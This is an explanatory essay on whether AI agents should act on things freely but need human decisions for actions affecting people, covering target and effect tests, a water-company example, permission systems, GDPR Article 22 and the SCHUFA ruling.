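# Restricting AI autonomy by whether an action affects people or only things

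## The rule and the two ways to read it

Under the people/things rule, an AI system may act on things without asking anyone, but a human must decide any action that affects a person's rights. No statute or company policy goes by that name, but versions of the idea appear in data protection law, in the terms AI companies set for their customers, in guidance from industry bodies, and in proposals to let autonomous weapons attack objects but never people. The intuition is that a machine wrongs someone if it refuses the wrong loan application, but not if it restarts the wrong server.

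### Agents, tool calls and automated decisions

The rule matters mainly because many AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, step by step, in software or the physical world. Definitions vary, so IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, describes agents by their common features: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Most of the agents in question are built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. Tools, which are pieces of software that can write to a database, control a device or make a payment, turn that text into action.

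A tool call is a single action that the agent requests. The model names a tool and supplies the details (close valve, number 4471), and other software carries out the request. Before that happens, software called the permission system checks the call and either lets it run, blocks it, or holds it for a human. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, users write "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules. The program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. Commands that only read, such as listing the files in a folder, normally run without a prompt. Because the program enforces these rules independently of the model, written instructions can change what the agent attempts but not what the program allows.

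An automated decision is a decision about a person made without meaningful human involvement. Such decisions are older than AI agents and don't require AI. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of an algorithm that sets a factory worker's pay for each shift based on its predictions of the worker's productivity, with nobody reviewing the figure.

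Tool calls and automated decisions only partly overlap. An agent that restarts a server makes a tool call but doesn't decide anything about a person. Automated decisions also don't require an agent, since a thirty-year-old program can make them when it rejects credit applications. Under the people/things rule, a permission system would hold every tool call that amounts to an automated decision about people and allow the rest.

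### What the words cover

Applying the rule requires deciding what each of its words means. An action is a change to the world or to a record. Reading a file changes nothing, so permission systems tend to allow it without review. Calculating a score for a customer is harder to classify because it changes only a number in a database. The rule doesn't cover omissions, because an agent that fails to reopen a valve has made no tool call that could be blocked.

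"Things" covers equipment, infrastructure, physical objects and data. Data is hard to classify because a database entry may also be a fact about somebody's life. A "person" is a living human being, often one who has never dealt with the agent or heard of it. Approval usually comes from someone who works for the organisation that runs the agent, rather than from the person who bears the consequences.

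Most current formulations of the rule cover more than the rights that a contract or statute gives. *Agentic AI and human rights* (2026), a guest article published by the British technology trade body techUK, proposes mandatory human authorisation whenever an agent's decision could do real damage to someone's "rights, livelihood, access to services or reputation". A person can lose a livelihood or a reputation without anyone infringing a legal right, so this wording requires authorisation for more actions than a rule limited to legal rights would.

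The strict version of the rule requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect. A weaker version only has someone review the action afterwards, usually because the person affected complained. Even prior approval can be a formality if someone clicks "approve" without being able to judge or stop the action. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, a joint article by a lawyer and an AI researcher, count oversight as meaningful only when the responsible party has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm.

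### Target test and effect test

The rule's largest ambiguity is the meaning of "affects". On one reading, the target test, an action affects people if the agent directs it at a person rather than a thing. On the other, the effect test, an action affects people if any person ends up affected, whatever the agent directed it at.

The same rule can give opposite instructions for the same act, depending on which test is used. Suppose an agent closes a valve under a street because a pipe has burst, and sixty households lose their water. Under the target test, the agent may go ahead because it is acting on a valve, which is a thing. Under the effect test, a human should have decided first because the households are affected.

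The target test is easier to apply. Often the tool call alone is enough, because the tool's name and the details supplied show what the agent is about to touch. The effect test needs a forecast that no tool call contains, including which homes lie downstream, how long the water will be off, and whether anyone there depends on a dialysis machine. Effects can also take several steps to arise. Artzt and deVadoss point out that any single step in an agent's workflow may look minor while the chain as a whole affects someone's job, credit or access to services.

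Taken literally, the effect test also covers almost everything a utility does, because almost all of it eventually affects customers, if only through their bills. Anyone who adopts the test therefore needs a threshold below which an effect does not count. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which rewrote the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions (Article 22), provides one. It treats a decision as significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a "similarly significant effect".

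The target test also has a weakness. An agent that shuts off the water to a household that has not paid operates a valve, but its action is aimed at the household. If only the object touched counted, the agent could cut off a family because valves are things, which no supporter of the rule could want. So the target has to be whatever the action is aimed at, and the tool call may not show that. A request to close a valve because a pipe has burst can be identical, except for the valve number, to a request to close one because a household has not paid. This makes the test harder to apply, since the permission system now needs to know why the agent wants the valve closed.

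### Two ways to be wrong

Any rule that sorts actions in advance can fail in two ways. It can let through an action that harms someone (a harmful pass), or it can hold an action for a human when none was needed (a needless stop). The target test is prone to harmful passes because plenty of harm reaches people through things. The effect test is prone to needless stops unless it has a high threshold.

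Needless stops can cause harm as well as delay. IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and that people who must constantly approve an agent's actions develop alert fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting whatever the machine proposes. A reviewer who has already approved two hundred harmless requests that day is more likely to miss a harmful one. Waiting can also do damage directly. For example, the burst keeps flooding basements while a request to close the street valve sits in a queue.

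### The water company

An invented water company makes the difference concrete. It runs an AI agent with access to its network controls and its customer database, and the agent can take eight actions:

| Action | Target test | Effect test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Restart a telemetry server | Agent alone | Agent alone | Agreed |
| (b) Lower pressure across a district at night | Agent alone | Human, if weaker flow counts as an effect | Contested |
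| (c) Close a street valve to stop a burst | Agent alone | Human | Contested |
| (d) Close one household's valve for arrears | Human | Human | Agreed |
| (e) Delete old meter readings | Agent alone | Human, if a customer may still need them | Contested |
| (f) Merge two customer records that look like duplicates | Unclear | Human, if the records may belong to two people | Contested |
| (g) Score customers for risk of arrears | Human | Depends on what happens to the score | Contested |
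| (h) Waive a late fee | Human | Human, if a benefit counts as an effect | Contested |

Only two of the eight are settled. The telemetry server collects readings from sensors around the network, and a restart costs a few minutes of data. Cutting off a household for debt is the opposite case, aimed at particular people and felt by them at once. (Some countries forbid it outright, whoever decides.)

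The action in (b) affects many people, most of them only slightly. Lower pressure at night reduces leakage while most of the district is asleep, but someone on a top floor may get no water at all. In (c) the action clearly affects people, and the dispute is about time, since waiting for a human may do more harm than letting the agent act. Deleting old meter readings can also affect people, though less obviously, because a customer may need them as evidence when disputing a bill from three years ago.

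The target test gives conflicting answers for action (f). Customer records are data, and therefore things, but they are also everything the company knows about who a customer is. If the two records belong to a father and son with the same name and address, merging them could assign one person's debt to the other.

The target test is usually the less strict one, but for (g) it is stricter. The agent is assessing people, yet a score that nobody uses changes nothing for them. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) treats this kind of scoring as profiling, the automated analysis or prediction of aspects of a person. In its example, an insurer profiles drivers by scoring them from their social media posts, and makes an automated decision when it bases their premiums on the scores without meaningful human involvement. For the water company, it therefore matters a great deal whether the list of high scorers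 goes to a member of staff or straight into action (d).

A decision that helps someone, such as waiving a fee, is not automatically exempt from human review, even though reviewing it can seem wasteful. The ICO counts approving a public benefit or licence, as well as refusing one, as a decision with a legal effect. An agent allowed to waive fees also decides, in effect, which customers still have to pay, and those customers have reason to complain.

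### Who states rules of this kind

Regulators, industry bodies and agent builders all publish rules like this one, though most include only part of it. They commonly require a human to decide what affects people, but seldom state that an agent may do as it likes with things. That permission is usually implied by a text that regulates only decisions about people.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, has the fullest current wording from an agent builder. It forbids customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and extends this to any step with a material effect on someone's rights, safety, use of essential services or similarly important interests. This is an effect test with a threshold. The sensitive areas include employment, housing, credit and critical infrastructure, so the policy would very likely cover (d) and might well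 cover (c). Separate OpenAI guidance for users of its ChatGPT agent goes further by ruling out automated decisions without human involvement in the management of critical infrastructure. That item doesn't mention an affected person, so a water company that followed it could be barred from letting its agent act without human involvement even when the action affects only things.

UK law is partial in a different way. It covers only decisions about people, and it no longer requires human involvement before most of them are made. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime built on safeguards. One safeguard is the right to ask for a human to intervene after the decision. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter on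 agentic AI, warns that agents' decisions with legal or significant effects may fall under the same provisions.

Other texts draw the line elsewhere. China's policy framework of 8 May 2026 (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*) calls for boundaries between decisions reserved for users, those that need a user's authorisation and those an agent may make autonomously. It does not sort decisions by whether they affect people or things, and it protects the agent's user, which in the water company's case is the company itself. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, whether they affect people or things. Anthropic offers an "auto mode" for Claude Code in which an automated classifier blocks tool calls that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's trusted environment. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely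 used standard for connecting agents to tools, has four behavioural labels that a tool's maker can attach: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. None records whether a person is affected, so a permission system that relied on these labels alone could not distinguish action (c) from action (d).

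## Why decisions about people might need a human

The main argument for the people/things rule starts from what an organisation owes to someone whose position it changes. It has three premises:

1. Whoever alters a person's rights owes that person reasons and a chance to answer.
2. Only a human can owe these things, or give them.
3. Actions on things raise no such claim.

Under this argument, a human must decide whenever an action alters a person's rights, but need not when it changes only a thing. The two settled cases at the water company fit this well. A household facing disconnection for arrears can ask why and reply that it paid in March, which a telemetry server cannot do.

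The argument supports requiring a human for decisions about people better than it supports letting AI act freely on things. If people have a claim to reasons that only a human can meet, then a human has to decide about people. Things have no such claim, but that removes only one ground for involving a human. Few people would let an agent run a nuclear reactor alone, for example. The freedom to act on things therefore depends on a further assumption, which supporters of the rule rarely state, that nothing else about an action on a thing is serious enough to require a human.

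### Dignity

People who accept the first premise defend it in different ways, and the most ambitious defence appeals to dignity. Germany's constitution of 1949 opens by declaring human dignity inviolable but doesn't define it. In 1956 the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig proposed a test for its violation: someone violates a person's dignity by degrading that person to an object, a mere means, a replaceable quantity. The formula draws on Kant's rule against treating humanity merely as a means. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took it up, and in 1969 applied it to data, in a case about a compulsory household survey. The state could not register and catalogue someone's whole personality, the court wrote, because that would treat the person like a thing open to inventory. (It upheld the survey, whose questions did not go that far.)

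Automated decisions seem easy to criticize under Dürig's formula, because a program takes a row of figures about a person and returns the same result for anyone with the same figures.

France's 1978 data law addressed a similar worry with a rule about who decides. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes its two central provisions. Section 2 barred courts from using automatic processing that describes a person's profile or personality as a basis for any decision that appraises human conduct. Government offices and private companies could use such processing as long as it was not the sole basis for their decision. Section 3 gave everyone a right to know and dispute the data and the logic that an organisation used against them.

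Few countries copied France until the EU's data protection directive of 1995. Article 15 of the directive, the predecessor of Article 22 of the GDPR, required member states to give every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and relied on processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Bygrave traces the provision to several concerns, ultimately human dignity, and argues that the insult of being judged by a machine could sometimes count as a significant effect in itself.

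Both laws were narrower than the people/things rule, because they covered only decisions that evaluate someone's character or conduct. On Bygrave's reading, Article 15 covers a bank computer's refusal to give a customer cash if the refusal is based on an automated analysis of their payment history, but not if it is based on an empty account. The customer goes without cash either way, but only the first refusal involves evaluating them. At the water company, Article 15 would have covered a disconnection based on a risk score, but perhaps not one that followed automatically from an unpaid balance.

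### Individual judgment and accountability

A more practical defence is that rules don't account for the details of particular cases. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) retells a story from data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it.

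Correcting a record solves Taylor's problem because the facts were wrong. But a rule can also go wrong when the facts are right. For example, a household may owe the water company money and also include someone who came home from hospital yesterday. That household needs someone with the power to depart from the rule.

The European Commission gave a related reason when it first proposed the directive in 1990. Bygrave reports that the Commission feared large institutions would decide solely from a person's "data shadow", and that the person would lose any ability to influence them.

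Accountability means that whoever makes a decision must answer for what happened. By 1992 the Commission was also worried that officials would give computer output too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate their own responsibility. Its example was an employer who rejects a job applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that American proposals rely too much on system-wide rules set in advance. They would add an individual right to contest AI decisions, so that the affected person can force an answer. Their model is due process, the constitutional guarantee of notice and some kind of hearing when the government takes something from a person. A machine could still make the original decision under such a right.

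Pope Leo XIV (2026) restated the case for human deciders, on grounds of both dignity and accountability, in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists on 30 October. He argued that machines are tools and not persons, and that some decisions must never be delegated. He said that entry on a target list or in a border control database can reduce someone to "a mere data point" (English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). This concern is close to Dürig's formula. Leo also opposed legal personhood for AI systems because it would leave the people they harm facing "a faceless entity".

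The address covers less than the people/things rule does. It reserves for humans decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force, which probably don't include refusing a loan. It also asks for effective, informed and responsible human oversight of those decisions, which can involve less than making them. Leo also didn't give machines general permission to act on things.

### Does it have to be a human?

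The first premise is too broad, because the law does not give a hearing to everyone whose rights change. A statute can greatly change a person's legal position without anyone consulting that person. Huq notes that American due process applies to decisions that single out a few people on facts particular to them, and cites two Denver tax cases that show the distinction. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that landowners who had to pay for paving their street had a right to a hearing. In 1915 it held that landowners had no such right when the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40%.

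By that standard, the water company owes a hearing to the household it cuts off, but not to each household in a district where it lowers the pressure at night. The claim to reasons and an answer therefore fits the target test much better than the effect test. The effect test needs a different justification, most obviously the size of the harm.

The argument from dignity has its own difficulty, because humans also treat people as objects. In 2006 the German court struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane with its passengers aboard. In a passage that Huq quotes, the court objected to treating people as objects and stripping them of their rights. Yet under that law only the defence minister could give the order, so a human would have made the decision. The court had cautioned in 1970 that Dürig's formula can only indicate a direction, since people are often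 mere objects of the law and must obey it whatever their interests.

Huq adds that a machine may sometimes be the more dignified option. A welfare applicant who sees a hurried official has to disclose personal failings to a powerful stranger, who may simply dislike the applicant. Some people would rather deal with a program. This is a good objection to assuming that everyone wants a human, but it supports letting people choose more than it supports automation. The directive allowed for choice, and Norway implemented Article 15 as a right that people could invoke if they wished, while Belgium banned the decisions outright. The people/things rule resembles the Belgian version, since the household gets a human decider whether it wants one or not.

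The second premise is that only humans can give reasons and only humans can owe them. The first claim looks weak. Human officials often give no reasons. Police officers stop people in the street without a written explanation, and the US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without comment. Huq argues that an automated system contains reasons, which its designers put there when they chose its goals and data. Since Huq wrote, language models have made it easy to produce reasons for a single case too. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public law blog, discusses a plan in Nevada to use a language model for disputed unemployment benefits. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend a ruling with its own analysis, which a human referee would sign or revise. Officials hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes,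 which would leave the referee little time to form independent reasons.

If machines can give reasons, the case for a human decider has to be that humans decide better, and the evidence casts doubt on that. American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked like a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Huq reports that differences between judges then rose sharply and almost doubled in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. This isn't conclusive, because a judge who departs from the guidelines for a good reason also adds to the differences. But Huq also cites a study of domestic violence defendants which estimated that machine forecasts could cut the share of repeat offenders among those released from 20% to 10%. In other research he cites, probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding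 them.

Huq also argues that letting people like Catherine Taylor appeal to a human has drawbacks. People whom the system rightly refused, whom Huq calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will appeal too, and the reviewer can't easily tell the two groups apart. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. Everyone who wins an appeal undeservedly also takes something, perhaps a housing subsidy, from somebody who needed it. Huq therefore judges the system as a whole by whether it makes fewer mistakes, and favors a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses this approach and suggests that the public's preference for human deciders may fade.

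The water company could design a procedure along these lines. Two weeks before a disconnection, the system would send the household the record of its debt and the rule that applies. The household could upload proof of payment or report an illness. Either would automatically suspend the disconnection until the system had checked it, and auditors would test a sample of outcomes each month. The household would get reasons and a chance to answer without a human deciding its case.

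One good reply to Huq is that individual appeals help repair the system. As Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out, a challenge to a single decision can expose an error that affects many others. Huq concedes that appeals may help find errors this way but expects audits to do it better. But auditors look for the faults they have thought of, and Taylor knew something about her own case that the designers of the background check had not anticipated.

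Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that machines should not take over decisions about people just because humans make them badly. They say such decisions involve special emotional and moral considerations, which comparisons of human and machine performance leave out. Their objection is strongest where nobody can count the errors. Researchers can check whether a released defendant offended again, but no later event shows whether a company should have cut off a family with a newborn baby, so human and machine error rates can't be compared for such decisions.

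Huq accepts much of this, and would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element. That is a large concession, because a great many decisions about people have one, including whether to disconnect a household. But Huq's reason was technical, because the programs of 2020 made predictions and could not weigh moral considerations. A language model can now write a relevant response to an argument that its designers never foresaw. If that weakens the claim that only a human can listen, it also weakens Huq's reason for leaving moral decisions to humans. Exempting those decisions from automation would then have to be justified by who has the authority to make an exception on the company's behalf.

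A water company owes its customers explanations, so the claim that only a human can owe reasons is literally false. But a customer needs someone who has the authority to reverse the decision and something to lose by getting it wrong. The company can appoint such a person without having them decide every case, so accountability requires an answerable human somewhere in the organisation, though not necessarily at the moment of decision. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) reviews the aims of the legal right to a human decision, from accuracy to dignity, concludes that the right has failed on all of them, and calls for other ways to foster human agency.

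### Pipes, animals and family photographs

The third premise gets less attention, perhaps because the standard examples are servers and valves. Flint, Michigan, a city notorious for lead in its drinking water, is a harder case. Flint had a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. In 2018, as Huq recounts, the city dropped the tool under pressure from the community and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer bad pipes per attempt. The tool made predictions about pipes, but those predictions also helped determine whose pipe the city would dig up next, which mattered to residents. Dropping the tool gave residents more of a say, but it probably also meant they drank from lead pipes for longer.

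Suppose a storage company's agent deletes a dormant account containing the only scans of a family's letters and photographs, whose originals burned in a house fire. The target test allows this because deleting files is an action on data. But the decision would have changed if the family had been able to say that no other copy existed. The first premise is supposed to protect that chance to speak, so the third premise is false as it stands. A supporter of the rule could repair the third premise by exempting things in which somebody has a strong interest. That brings back the effect test and its forecasting problem, since a deletion request doesn't show whether another copy exists.

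Animals raise a different problem. Since 1990 the German Civil Code has stated that animals are not things, but it applies the law of things to them unless another provision specifies otherwise. An agent that runs a poultry barn might slow the fans on a hot night to save electricity and suffocate thousands of birds. Nobody owed the hens reasons, and they could not have replied, so the case does not refute the third premise. But the action would still be terrible, and a human would have good reason to take the decision even if, as Kant held, our duties concerning animals are really duties to ourselves. The case therefore contradicts the further assumption that an action on a thing gives no other reason to involve a human.

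A statute can give a river a claim. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and created an office, held by two people, to speak for it. A company can now give them its reasons for drawing water in the spawning season, and they can answer. The same act by an AI agent could therefore count as acting on a thing in one country and on a person in another.

Heritage belongs partly to people not yet born, who cannot be consulted. In 2016 the International Criminal Court sentenced Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi to nine years in prison for attacks on shrines in Timbuktu. The judges recognised that the attacks harmed the city's people and others well beyond it, but wrote that crimes against property are generally less grave than crimes against persons. Since that ranking holds only generally, it justifies a default under which agents may act on things, with exceptions for what is irreplaceable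 or alive. Those exceptions are easy to enforce where a register exists, as it does for listed buildings and protected habitats, but there is no register of family photographs.

### Before the action or after it

Of the three grounds, only dignity supports prior approval even when the outcome can be put right. If the wrong is that a machine judged a person, it is complete once the organisation acts on that judgment. Restoring the household's water after a later review can't change how the company treated the household. But dignity supports prior approval only for actions that involve judging people, and many actions that affect people don't.

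The need for individual judgment usually justifies only a review after the decision, because a reviewer can still consider a fact that the rule left out, as long as the company can undo the damage. A company can refund a late fee but can't undo a week without water, so this is another reason a human should decide before a disconnection. The Commission took a similar position on lending in 1992. A bank could grant loans on an automatic score alone, but after a poor score it had to protect the applicant, for instance by delaying the final answer until staff had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

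Accountability justifies human review only after a decision is made. Somebody must be able to explain the decision, reverse it and bear the consequences, but that person need not have approved it beforehand. Compulsory approval can even make it harder to tell who is responsible, because the company can blame a clerk who clicks through two hundred disconnections a day. For most decisions, current UK law offers human intervention on request afterwards. This is defensible on grounds of accountability, and also on grounds of individual judgment where the company can reverse what it did. It does little for a customer who objects to being judged by a machine at all.

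## What counts as affecting a person: the GDPR test

The most developed legal definition of "affects a person" is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 protects the data subject, the person whom the data describe, from certain decisions that a machine makes alone. The leading ruling on it is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. The Court held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the data subject or affects that person "similarly significantly".

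The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains, although the article is worded as a right, which suggests that someone has to claim it. In effect, the Court chose Belgium's approach to the old directive over Norway's.

Article 22 combines the two readings of the people/things rule. Its third condition is an effect test with a threshold, but the effect must fall on the person whose data the machine processed, which is closer to the target test. Closing the street valve in action (c) affects sixty households but involves no data about any of them, so Article 22 doesn't apply.

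### A decision by a machine alone

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the Court reads the word broadly, to cover any act that has one of the listed effects. An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 by calling the act an update or a calculation. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. A single tool call can also count as a decision, for instance if an agent changes a customer's status from "active" to "closed".

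Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, "including profiling". "Solely" excludes decisions in which a human is meaningfully involved. "Including" suggests that profiling is just one way to meet the condition, so Article 22, unlike the 1995 directive, doesn't seem to require an evaluation of anyone's character. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 give the example of speeding fines issued purely on camera evidence, which are automated decisions even though nobody has profiled the driver. The older, narrower reading remains possible, because Recital 71 still describes a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of someone.

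### Legal and similarly significant effects

Legal effects are the easier half of the third condition. The authorities' examples include cancelling someone's contract, denying them child or housing benefit that the law grants, and refusing them entry to a country.

The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. The guidelines' criteria are whether a decision could seriously affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Decisions about credit, health services, jobs and university places usually qualify.

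Most targeted advertising does not significantly affect a person under the GDPR. The guidelines give the example of an advertisement for a fashion shop aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. But they warn that repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial trouble could qualify, since that person may sign up and fall further into debt. Charging a person so much that they are shut out of a service also qualifies, but a slightly higher price probably does not.

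These examples show why the test is hard to automate. An agent that places advertisements makes the same tool call in both cases, and only the finances of the person who sees the advertisement differ. To apply the threshold properly, an organisation may have to learn more about people than it otherwise would, which is in tension with the law's aim of protecting personal data.

### Three exceptions

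A decision that meets all three conditions is still lawful under any of three exceptions:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion.
- **Explicit consent.** The data subject has expressly agreed.

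Most of the argument is about the word "necessary" in the contract exception. Under the guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need a program to draw up the shortlist, but automation isn't necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. An employer with thirty applications, for example, could have someone read them.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, the Court of Justice of the EU requires the statute to provide these three safeguards, as well as sound statistical methods and measures against error and discrimination. Automated decisions may rely on sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves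 a substantial public interest. Under Recital 71, automated decisions should not concern a child.

Article 22 is therefore weaker than the strict people/things rule. It requires a human to take part in the decision unless an exception applies. In that case a machine may decide, and a human has to look at the case only if the person asks, by which time the decision may have taken effect.

### SCHUFA: a score as a decision

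SCHUFA is a German company that rates people's creditworthiness for lenders and other businesses. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

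OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg whether producing a score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone.

The Court answered yes, though SCHUFA's position was a natural one. A surveyor who reports damp in a house hasn't refused anybody a mortgage, even if the bank always refuses mortgages on damp houses. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. On the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score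 is too low. A score that plays a "determining role" in the grant of credit affects the person significantly, so producing it is itself a decision.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection that could arise when two companies split a decision between them. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but only from whoever makes that decision. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information. The bank might owe it, but generally couldn't provide it, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA arrives at its scores.

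The ruling makes scoring of this kind unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. A credit agency often has no contract with the people it scores and no explicit consent from them, so it may depend on a statute. Germany had one, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was good enough, because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that if the provision was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of Article 22.

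SCHUFA matters to the people/things rule because, after the ruling, writing a number to a database can be an action on a person, even though it looks like a clear case of acting on a thing. Whether it counts as one depends on what somebody else later does with the number. If a bank follows the score and a landlord gives it little weight, the same calculation about the same person may be a decision in the first case and not in the second. The tool call that produces the score doesn't show which case applies, so whoever runs the scoring system has to know how its customers use the scores.

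Adding a human later in the process doesn't necessarily stop a decision from counting as automated either. If a loan officer signs every refusal but draws strongly on the agency's score, the agency has already made an automated decision.

The Court didn't say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". "Almost all cases" is enough, but half of them might not be. Counting refusals can also mislead. Suppose a bank rejects 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. That looks like heavy reliance on the score, but people with low scores often have debts and missed payments that would worry an officer who had never seen it. Cases where the score conflicts with the rest of the file are better evidence. If the officer nearly always follows the score in those cases, the officer isn't contributing much. It is also unclear whether good scores count. The Wiesbaden court's finding concerned low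 scores, and a good score may not guarantee a loan, but the Court didn't distinguish between the two in its answer.

### What the person can demand to know

After SCHUFA established who has to explain a score, the Court ruled in February 2025 on what the explanation must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The customer asked how the check worked and spent years in proceedings trying to get a useful answer.

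The Court held that people are entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. One acceptable method is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, for example that one missed payment instead of three would have led to approval.

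Trade secrets don't automatically defeat the request. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. So a company can no longer flatly refuse, as happened with OQ's request.

The words "actually applied" could be a problem for agents built on language models. A model can easily write a plausible reason for refusing a contract, but that reason may not describe the process that produced the refusal.

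### Who and what the test leaves out

Article 22 protects the data subject, who is often not the only person affected. For example, a water account usually has one name on it. If an agent disconnects the household, the account holder's partner, children and lodger lose their water too, but the company has made no decision about them in the sense of Article 22. So they can't demand that a human review their case, even if one of them is on dialysis.

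The test doesn't cover decisions made without personal data. This exempts the street valve, and also the lower night pressure in (b) if the agent uses flow readings for the whole district rather than individual households' meters. These actions may have much worse effects than a refused phone contract. The test doesn't protect businesses as such either. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so it may cover a baker trading under her own name but not an incorporated bakery.

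Groups present a related difficulty. Suppose an agent ranks neighbourhoods for pipe replacement by the age of the pipes and the cost of digging, and a poor district comes last each year. Everyone there is worse off, but the agent has made no decision about any particular resident. As with the Denver property tax, the law treats this as a general policy, and anyone who objects has to use politics, utility regulation or discrimination law.

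Small effects can also add up. An agent might withhold a five-euro goodwill credit from customers who it predicts will not complain. No individual loses enough to meet the threshold, yet across 200,000 customers the company keeps a million euros. Small effects can also accumulate for one person over time, through dozens of minor refusals by different companies. Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so none of these decisions would meet the threshold.

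The GDPR is a law about personal data and was never meant to govern equipment such as valves, so these omissions are not necessarily defects in it. But a general rule about AI agents that uses its definition will have the same omissions.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows the change. It is a draft of 22 June in which the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, marked up the Commission's text.

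The Commission replaced the data subject's right with a statement that significant decisions may rest solely on automated processing "only where" an exception applies. It also widened the contract exception, so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objected to the plan in *The Digital Omnibus* as an attempt to "weaken Article 22", which it regards as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

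The first change may matter less than it seems, because the "only where" wording forbids the same decisions as before and fits the Court's view that Article 22 is a prohibition. But the GDPR lets people go to court over violations of their "rights under this Regulation", so dropping the word "right" could let companies argue that people have no grounds to sue.

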